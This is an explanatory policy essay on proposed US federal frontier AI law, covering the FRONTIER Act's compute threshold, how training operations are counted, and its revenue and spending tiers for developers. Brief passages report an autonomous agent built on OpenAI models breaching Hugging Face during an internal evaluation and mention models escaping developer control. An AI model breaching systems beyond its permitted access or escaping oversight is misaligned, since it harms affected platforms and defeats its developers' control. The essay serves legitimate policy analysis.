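# Designing a comprehensive federal AI law for large frontier developers

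## What a comprehensive federal AI bill is and where the current proposals came from

A comprehensive federal AI bill is a proposed act of the United States Congress that would set national rules for artificial intelligence across many subjects. Most AI bills in Congress are much narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, counted five major federal proposals on chatbots alone, in addition to others on defense, elections and financial scams. A chatbot bill only needs rules for whoever offers a chatbot, while the drafters of a comprehensive bill have to decide which companies have duties, which agency oversees them and what happens to existing state laws. They usually also add provisions on jobs, research and security.

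Congress has never enacted a law of this kind, though it had several proposals before it in 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes Sen. Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as an effort to overcome resistance in Congress by combining limits on state AI laws with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. The American Leadership in AI Act combines more than 20 earlier proposals into six titles (main divisions). The proposal that focuses on the most powerful AI models comes from Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It has three versions, none of which has become law.

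### Models and frontier developers

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training that fits a finished model to a task or a style of behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the theft of weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

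Deployment means making a model available to others. The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), excludes access that a developer grants mainly so that an outsider can help build or evaluate the model. A company's internal use of a model is also not deployment, and the act addresses it separately.

Under the same act, a foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

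Few companies are large frontier developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that the proposal's main duties would reach. The sponsors present this narrow scope as an advantage. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argued that smaller firms could keep building new technology without working through federal red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

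A better reason, probably, is that the worst outcomes depend on decisions that only the developer makes. Whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control depends on how the company trained it, what dangers it tested for and how well it guarded the weights. A bank or hospital that later buys access has no say in those decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A law about how customers use AI would hardly have applied to the incident.

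A law on frontier developers leaves some harms from AI to other statutes. For example, an employer can reject good applicants on the advice of a flawed model that is far less advanced than frontier models, and a cheap chatbot can harm a teenager.

Events in 2026 also helped the frontier approach. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dated the change in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack and defense capabilities. In the preceding months, Trump administration officials had dismissed worries about AI and national security and worked mainly on overriding state AI safety laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* described catastrophic risk from foundation models as one of the few subjects of AI legislation to gain momentum that year.

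### From draft to binding rule

A sponsor may begin with a discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment before it is introduced. Obernolte and Trahan released one on June 4, 2026, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte asked for responses from stakeholders, experts and the public in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The first page of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), still has blank spaces for a bill number and a committee.

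When a bill is introduced, it receives a number, and the chamber refers it to the committees that handle its subjects. The FRONTIER Act was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23 and referred the same day to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A committee that wants to advance a bill holds a markup, a session at which members propose amendments, vote on them and decide whether to send the result to the full chamber. Most bills never receive a markup. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the referral.

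A bill that clears committee must pass both the House and the Senate in identical words and then go to the President for signature. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so a bill that only one party supports tends to stall there.

A recent bill on environmental permits gives an idea of how fast Congress moves. Senate negotiators released compromise text on September 30, 2026, and amended it after hearing other senators' concerns, and the Senate passed it on November 19. The House approved the Senate's text on December 1 and sent it to the President, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Holland & Knight pointed out in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) that the Senate would have to act again if the House changed anything. Those two months came at the end of negotiations that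 had run through the entire two-year Congress. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them if they still want them.

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency. The agency usually sets them through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give that official 180 days to write three sets of rules. These would cover the minimum contents of developers' safety plans, the licensing of outside verifiers, and the criteria for when a change to a model or safety plan is big enough to trigger new duties.

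Six months is a short time to write rules this difficult. Companies that already qualify as large frontier developers would have to publish their safety plans within a year of enactment, which would give them about six months to work from the rules if those came out on time. If the rules were late, the companies might have to write their plans before knowing the minimum requirements.

Creating the new official position could also be politically difficult. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework opposed creating a federal rulemaking body to regulate AI broadly, according to Lennett. It is debatable whether that objection covers an official whose rules concern only catastrophic risk from frontier models.

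### The state laws behind the federal text

States acted on AI before Congress did. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and state legislatures kept writing them. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the frontier provisions of the Obernolte-Trahan draft closely track the approach of three state measures. All three require large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, report on new models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

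California's SB 53 is the oldest of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, and the federal draft copies both deadlines. A violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, which the federal draft does not require.

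New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and higher penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must also keep their ownership and identifying information on file with the state up to date. The act lets a state agency write further rules.

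Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline, $3 million ceiling and filing requirement as New York's law, and whistleblower protections like California's. Unlike those states' laws, it requires large frontier developers to undergo audits by independent third parties. The Illinois legislature passed the bill in May 2026, and in June it was awaiting the governor's signature. In its July summary of the FRONTIER Act, Trahan's office grouped SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a state frontier-safety statute, but gave no signing date.

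The federal drafters went further than Illinois on outside checks. They proposed that the government license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that do the checking, with the power to revoke those licenses. Illinois has no similar system. An early version of Virginia's SB 384 would have set up IVO licensing, but the version that became law only orders a study.

### The three versions

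- **June 4, 2026: the June draft.** Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They never introduced it in that form.
- **July 23, 2026: the July bill.** The two introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four cosponsors, two from each party. The full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.
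- **November 19, 2026: the November outline.** Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act, with bill text to follow, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Under the rewrite, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The text was still unreleased on November 29, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on December 1 that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

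The June draft was comprehensive in the plainest sense. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft sets out four titles:

| Title | Main contents |
|---|---|
| I. Frontier AI governance | A basis in law for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models; safety plans, model reports and incident reports; licensed verifiers; whistleblower protection; a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development; higher penalties for fraud committed with AI; a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech |
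| II. Workforce | Grants and scholarships for AI education; better labor market data and job forecasts; disclosure of AI's part in mass layoffs; a study of aid for displaced workers |
| III. Cybersecurity | Renewal until 2035 of the law under which companies share information about cyber threats; grants to maintainers of critical open-source software; a report on how well companies protect model weights |
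| IV. Research, development and international cooperation | Facilities for testing AI systems; coalitions with like-minded governments on technical standards; public data sets, prizes and a shared national pool of computing resources for researchers |

Title I covers more than its name suggests. Its fraud penalties and speech study have no special connection to frontier models, and they would apply or matter well beyond the few companies that train those models.

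The July bill keeps only a reduced version of the frontier part. It has nine sections, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and none of them deals with fraud, speech or whistleblowers. One new section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

So the July bill is less comprehensive than the June draft. It is closer to a complete code for one class of company, with the duties, outside checks, penalties and rule on state law in a single text. Whistleblower protection would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460, which went to the House Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and has not had a markup.

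## Deciding which models are covered: the training compute threshold

Every duty in the July bill depends on the term "frontier model". To qualify, a model must be a general-purpose foundation model, be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce, and have taken more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Because the bill counts both, a developer can't get under the threshold by changing the number format.

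The July bill counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) pointed out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

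The threshold of 10^26 operations is mostly a convention. The Future of Privacy Forum found it in the June draft and in the California, New York and Illinois measures, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported the same figure in a rival federal bill from 2025. A shared threshold lets companies keep one set of records, but its wide use is not evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations rather than at half as many.

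### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate the count from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts (nearly all of them are weights). The other is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

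training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer then spends 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. For Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25. This matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

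The formula overestimates compute for sparse models if it includes all their parameters, because these models use only some of them to process each token. A sparse model with 1 trillion parameters might use 50 billion per token. For training on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations with all the parameters and 6 × 10^24 with only the active ones. The smaller figure is correct because the bill counts operations, and inactive parameters add none. The formula underestimates compute for training on very long documents, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the length of the text.

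Deciding what to count is harder for reinforcement learning, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, many of which the developer throws away. Suppose that in the example above, 7 × 10^24 of the 10^25 operations went into generating attempts and only 3 × 10^24 into adjusting the weights. A developer that counted only the adjustments would report a total of 9.9 × 10^25 and have no duties under the bill. The bill's reference to computing "for" reinforcement learning probably includes the attempts, but a developer this close to the threshold has a reason to argue that it doesn't.

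The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives fuller instructions. Its general rule is that providers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to run safety evaluations doesn't count. No rulemaking in section 3 of the July bill directly covers how to count computing, so a drafter could usefully add one.

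The phrase "substantial modification" also needs revision. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines it elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. But releasing weights takes no training compute, and the definition applies only to models that are already frontier models, while the count is meant to determine whether a model is one. The drafters presumably meant any further training that changes the model.

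### Hard cases

Suppose a start-up downloads an open model, one whose weights anyone can copy, that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and spends 10^22 operations fine-tuning it for legal work. The fine-tuned model's count seems to include the original run, which would make it a frontier model. It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer. The bill applies that label to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. If the phrase refers to the model's total, the start-up must provide model reports and incident reports, even though it contributed only one part in 20,000 of the computing. If it refers to the entity's own computing, the start-up has no obligations.

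California's SB 53 is clearer. The text that CounselStack reproduces requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. The European Commission chose a numerical rule for companies that modify another firm's model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, such a company becomes responsible as the model's provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the start-up's model, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff for the most powerful class of models is a third of 10^25 operations.

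Either rule would exempt the legal start-up, which seems right. Both would also exempt someone who uses little compute to fine-tune an open model and remove its safeguards. Training compute is a poor measure of that danger, and a duty to publish a report would probably do little to reduce it. The law would do better to regulate the original developer's decision to release the weights.

A company can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 15 trillion tokens of text, and the company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on that text. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Under the July bill, probably only those operations count, even if training the large model took 3 × 10^26, because the small model had its own training run and did not modify the large one. If the text is private,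 the European Commission would add the computing used to generate it, about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The total would be 1.47 × 10^25, about a seventh of the American threshold.

If one company trained both models, it is already a frontier developer. But its safety plan and model reports only have to cover its frontier models, so it could release the small model without covering it in either, even if that model had learned much of the large one's dangerous knowledge.

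The July bill leaves a wider gap by not counting the computing done when a model is used. A developer can get better answers from a model by letting it reason at length, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 training operations to gain an ability that a model working longer on each answer gains with only 10^24. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, whose reference to computing used for training would have to be stretched quite far to cover computing at the time of use.

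For now the gap is likely smaller than Ansari's ratio of 100 suggests, because companies tend to build reasoning models on large base models. Adding all the compute used to run a model to its total would be a bad fix, because the total would then mostly measure popularity. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates, so it would pass 10^26 after 125 trillion tokens, even if it were harmless.

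The last case is a theft during an unfinished training run. A developer plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations and has used 7.5 × 10^25 when someone steals the weights. The July bill covers companies that have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that the developer already has duties. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the stolen model was trained with fewer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the bill's duties as starting on the day training passes 10^26 operations. On that reading, nobody has to report this theft unless the developer has already trained another frontier model and the reporting duty extends to its unfinished models.

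Under SB 53, the words "intends to use" make a company a frontier developer from the start of the training run. A federal drafter could borrow those words and add that an unfinished model counts as a frontier model for incident reports. The addition matters more, because stolen weights can be dangerous before the developer considers the model finished.

### The argument over compute

The best reason to use such an indirect measure is that a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts, so it can prepare a safety plan while the model is still in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this among the strengths of compute thresholds, along with fairly authoritative methods of measurement and the possibility that data center operators could verify the figures. A compute threshold also applies whether or not anyone has identified a danger.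 This matters because, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

A training compute threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is low.

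Supporters sometimes describe compute as hard to dispute, which is true mainly for people who can see the developer's records. When companies don't disclose enough, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method against models with known figures and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. A model estimated at 10^26 could therefore easily have a true figure of 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it examined all rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. The July bill has the same weakness, because no auditor checks a company's claim that it falls below the threshold.

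The law counts a training run's total compute, so spreading the run over several data centers wouldn't change the count, but it would make a false count harder to detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats distributed training as a serious threat to thresholds because it considers a stricter regime, in which governments restrain dangerous training by monitoring large computing clusters. Distributed training is less of a threat to a disclosure law for companies that mostly want to comply.

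A more serious objection is that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. Meanwhile, companies keep making their largest training runs larger. A fixed threshold would therefore cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing new models as capable as those covered today. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The July bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. After the bill was introduced, the Canary Institute was preparing comments to the sponsors that included a proposal to let officials lower it.

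Compute is also only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. The California report notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of computing, and that the measure ignores how widely people adopt a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives computing for pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage of training, as an example of a proxy that became less reliable. Early rules relied on it, but reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use later became more important. The July bill counts computing for reinforcement learning but not computing at the time of use.

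The usual reply is that a threshold should only be a filter. The California report concludes that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an easy first screen for companies that deserve a closer look. Ansari also considers them useful but insufficient. The July bill largely follows this advice. Crossing the threshold triggers reporting duties, and the larger companies must then assess whether each frontier model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

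I find this reply convincing for harmless models above the threshold, since wrongly covering one only creates some paperwork. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get the closer look.

### How many models are over the line

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so any count of models above a threshold depends on estimates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude figure speculative. The list has 33 models at or above 10^25.

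In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. The projections count all the versions a company builds from one original training run as a single model, but under the July bill a new version could need its own report.

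The bill's workability depends more on how many companies it covers than on how many models, and the number of companies grows more slowly when the same few firms keep training new models. Still, a threshold that covered a handful of models in 2025 could cover hundreds by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle the larger number or raise the threshold.

### Testing capability instead

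Since the danger comes from what a model can do, a law could define frontier models by capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do something similar in their safety plans, where each sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, defines covered models by capability in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). His definition covers a model, or a system of several models, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health or safety. It also covers a model that someone could modify to do so. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the process for deciding which capabilities qualify. Providers would have to give the National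 Security Agency access to such a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it.

Warner's definition could cover the distilled model and the model that reasons for a long time, if they were dangerous enough. Its weakness is that a company may not know whether the law applies to it. Almost any capable model might be one that someone "could" modify to do something dangerous, and a company would have to test its model to find out. Violations would cost at least $100,000 a day. The access duty also depends on a model's release, so it probably would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

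Another option is to compare models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. This definition keeps up with progress without new legislation. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would eventually drop out of coverage as rivals released better ones, even though those releases wouldn't make it any safer.

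The EU combines compute and capability. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models with these capabilities are classified as having "systemic risk" and face the heaviest duties, though a provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the act as also requiring that the model present a systemic risk, which the act defines separately.

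The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations. The July bill has no such provision. ESM3 used a hundredth of the compute that the bill requires, and a model specialized in proteins might not count as a foundation model.

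A designation power would let officials regulate a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold. It would also make coverage less predictable for smaller developers, whom the sponsors have promised to leave alone. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by requiring published criteria, test evidence about the specific model and a chance for the developer to respond before any duties began.

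## Deciding which companies are covered: revenue and spending thresholds

Once a company has trained a frontier model, its duties under both the June draft and the July bill depend on its finances. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the July bill, argued that AI developers should not all face the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small lab can probably manage a report on each new model, but a safety plan with yearly audits takes more staff, and continuous assessment by an outside body takes even more.

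CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that existing frontier AI rules largely agree on method, such as assessing risks and publishing a safety plan, but differ on what they govern. The financial tests also differ:

| Text | Any frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | More than $50 million in revenue in the prior calendar year | More than $500 million in revenue in the prior calendar year | No such tier |
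| July bill | No financial test | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| California's SB 53 | No financial test | More than $500 million in revenue in the prior calendar year | No such tier |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No financial test | A revenue test | No such tier |

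The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's definition of a large frontier developer largely matched the state laws. Its $50 million minimum for ordinary frontier developers was new, but the July bill dropped it. The July figures are the latest in bill text because the November outline has not yet been drafted as a bill.

The meaning of "large" also changed between the June draft and the July bill. In the June draft, all frontier developers had to publish model reports and report safety incidents, while large ones also needed a safety plan and a licensed outside verifier, as ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains. In the July bill, a large developer needs a safety plan and a simpler compliance audit, and only very large developers need the licensed verifier.

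### Five invented companies

The examples below show the differences, assuming that each company has trained a frontier model. "Spending" means AI development spending over the past three years.

| Company | Revenue | Spending | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-product lab | $20 million over three years | $3 billion | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Steady small seller | $30 million a year | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Large |
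| Conglomerate | $100 billion last year | $0.8 billion | Large | Frontier developer |
| Mid-sized lab | $600 million last year, $1 billion over three years | $2 billion | Large | Large |
| Leading lab | $4 billion last year, $9 billion over three years | $30 billion | Large | Very large |

Both versions regulate the pre-product lab too lightly. The $3 billion it spends on research is more than enough to build a dangerous model, but the lab would have had no duties under the June draft because it sold almost nothing. The July bill requires it to publish model reports and report incidents, but not to write a safety plan, which it could surely afford to do.

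Coverage changes most for the steady small seller, which goes from no coverage under the June draft to the middle tier under the July bill. Both versions set a $50 million revenue threshold, but the June draft applied it to a single year and the July bill applies it to the total over three years. A company therefore meets the July threshold with average revenue of about $17 million a year.

The conglomerate would instead drop a tier. This makes some sense, because most of its $100 billion in revenue might come from groceries and insurance, which have nothing to do with how dangerous its model is. But $0.8 billion is enough to fund a serious AI program. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip of 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The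 conglomerate could pay for five such runs and stay below $1 billion.

That estimate also suggests that the July bill's lack of a minimum for ordinary frontier developers matters less than it seems, because few start-ups can spend $140 million on one training run. But if the price halved every year, the same run would cost under $20 million after three years, and the lowest tier would start to include fairly small companies.

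Overall, the July bill's greater weight on spending is an improvement. Spending gives some idea of how advanced a company's models are and whether it can afford to comply. Revenue adds information about how many customers the company has, but a model can be stolen, or escape its developer's control, before it has any customers. A drafter could reasonably drop the revenue test from the large tier and keep only the $1 billion spending test.

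If the revenue test stays, it needs a definition of "gross revenue", which neither text provides. If the pre-product lab keeps an average of $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it earns $40 million a year, or $120 million over the three years. If that interest counts as revenue, the lab meets the $50 million test without selling anything and becomes a large frontier developer.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act uses a different test. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system whose training used more than $100 million of computing, at U.S. cloud prices, and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the prior year. This test would also exclude the pre-product lab and any company that kept its best model for internal use.

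Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposes requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This would cover the pre-product lab, since investors who put in $3 billion presumably value it at more than $1 billion. But the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it might cover firms that have never trained a large model. A stock market downturn could also halve a company's value without making its models any less dangerous.

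### Which real companies fall in each tier

The accord on AI regulation that industry leaders signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides a good first list of companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the signers. The placements below are estimates, because companies do not publish their spending in the July bill's categories.

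Google and Meta are almost certainly very large frontier developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, and Meta had about $200 billion. Each spends more than $40 billion a year on research and development of all kinds, so either could reach $10 billion in AI development spending over three years by using a modest share of that budget.

OpenAI is very probably in the same tier. Press reports put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, and it spends billions of dollars a year on research. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, a rate that would take it past $5 billion within months. Its development spending is less clear from public figures, but has probably passed $10 billion too.

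xAI's placement depends on its relatives. It merged with the social network X in 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX acquired the combined firm in February 2026. Revenue from rockets and satellites can therefore count toward xAI's total, which probably puts it above $5 billion. xAI has also spent heavily on its own data centers, and the July bill is unclear on how much of that counts.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily pass the revenue tests and probably the spending tests, but they have duties only if they have trained a model above the compute threshold themselves. A company does not become a frontier developer by selling chips or cloud computing to one.

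The middle tier could be nearly empty. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms producing frontier systems at five to ten. If five or six of those are very large, only a few remain for the other two tiers. Some newer labs could join them. Safe Superintelligence, cofounded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model before it earned much, it would closely resemble the pre-product lab.

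Large frontier developers must file a statement with the Under Secretary, who publishes a registry of those that have filed. The statement lists names, offices, major owners and contacts, but not revenue or spending. A private company that decides it is below the thresholds files nothing, and nobody routinely checks its figures. A drafter could require every frontier developer to report its total revenue and spending to the Under Secretary confidentially each year. The cost would be small for a company that already keeps accounts.

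### Affiliates and the timing of the tests

Both federal texts add a company's figures to those of its affiliates, roughly the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Without this rule, a technology group could put its AI lab in a subsidiary with little revenue and keep it out of the upper tiers.

The wording has a gap, however. Both the June draft and the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives describe an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or has one of two similar relationships through that intermediary. Federal securities rules also include companies that control others directly. Read literally, the bill covers a grandparent company but not a parent. If the conglomerate owned its AI lab directly, the lab could argue that the $100 billion was not its affiliate's revenue. A court might well reject that argument,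 but adding the words "directly or indirectly" would prevent it.

Neither text defines control, which matters because several big technology companies own minority stakes in AI labs. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025. On an ordinary reading that isn't control, so Microsoft's revenue would not count as OpenAI's. OpenAI passes the tests without Microsoft's revenue, but a young lab with one dominant investor might not pass without that investor's revenue.

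The July bill applies its tests on the first day of every month, using figures from the preceding 36 months. If a lab's three-year spending passes $1 billion on October 14, several years after the law takes effect, and its revenue is also high enough, it becomes a large frontier developer on November 1. It then has 90 days, until January 30, to publish its safety plan, hire an auditor and register. A company that enters the very large tier also has 90 days to get a licensed verifier. Companies that already qualify when the law passes have longer.

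The June draft's test was slower because it was based on the previous calendar year. A lab that passed $500 million in revenue in February would not have counted as a large developer until the following January. The monthly test is better for an industry that changes this fast.

Ninety days is a short time to write a first safety plan, but companies should be able to predict when they will cross a threshold. A lab that spends $50 million a month takes 20 months to reach $1 billion, so it could start writing its plan a year before it gets there.

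Companies can also leave a tier, and the bill has no special rule for this. For example, a lab might spend $700 million in 2027, mostly on one frontier model, and $200 million in each later year. At the start of 2030 its three-year total is $1.1 billion, so it counts as large if its revenue also qualifies. A year later the total falls to $600 million, and the lab no longer needs a safety plan, even if customers still use the 2027 model every day. A sensible fix would keep the duties in place as long as the company offers or uses a frontier model it trained while in the higher tier.

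If the lab later grew again, it would probably get no second grace period, because the 90 days run from the date a developer "first qualifies".

### What counts as AI spending

The July bill uses the term "AI-related development expenditures", which covers amounts paid or incurred that are "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. An amount counts whether the company records it as an immediate expense or capitalizes it, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the cost over several years.

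The definition clearly includes researchers' salaries and rented computing for a training run. Whether it includes data centers is less clear. The mention of capitalized amounts suggests that the drafters wanted to include at least some buildings and chips, but a company may use the same data center both for training and for answering customers' questions.

Consider a lab with enough revenue for the top tier. It has spent $8 billion on salaries, data and rented computing, and another $6 billion on a data center that it uses 40% for development and 60% for customers. There are three ways to count:

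- If construction doesn't count, the total is $8 billion and the lab is large.
- If only the development share counts, the total is $10.4 billion and the lab is very large.
- If the entire data center counts, the total is $14 billion and the lab is again very large.

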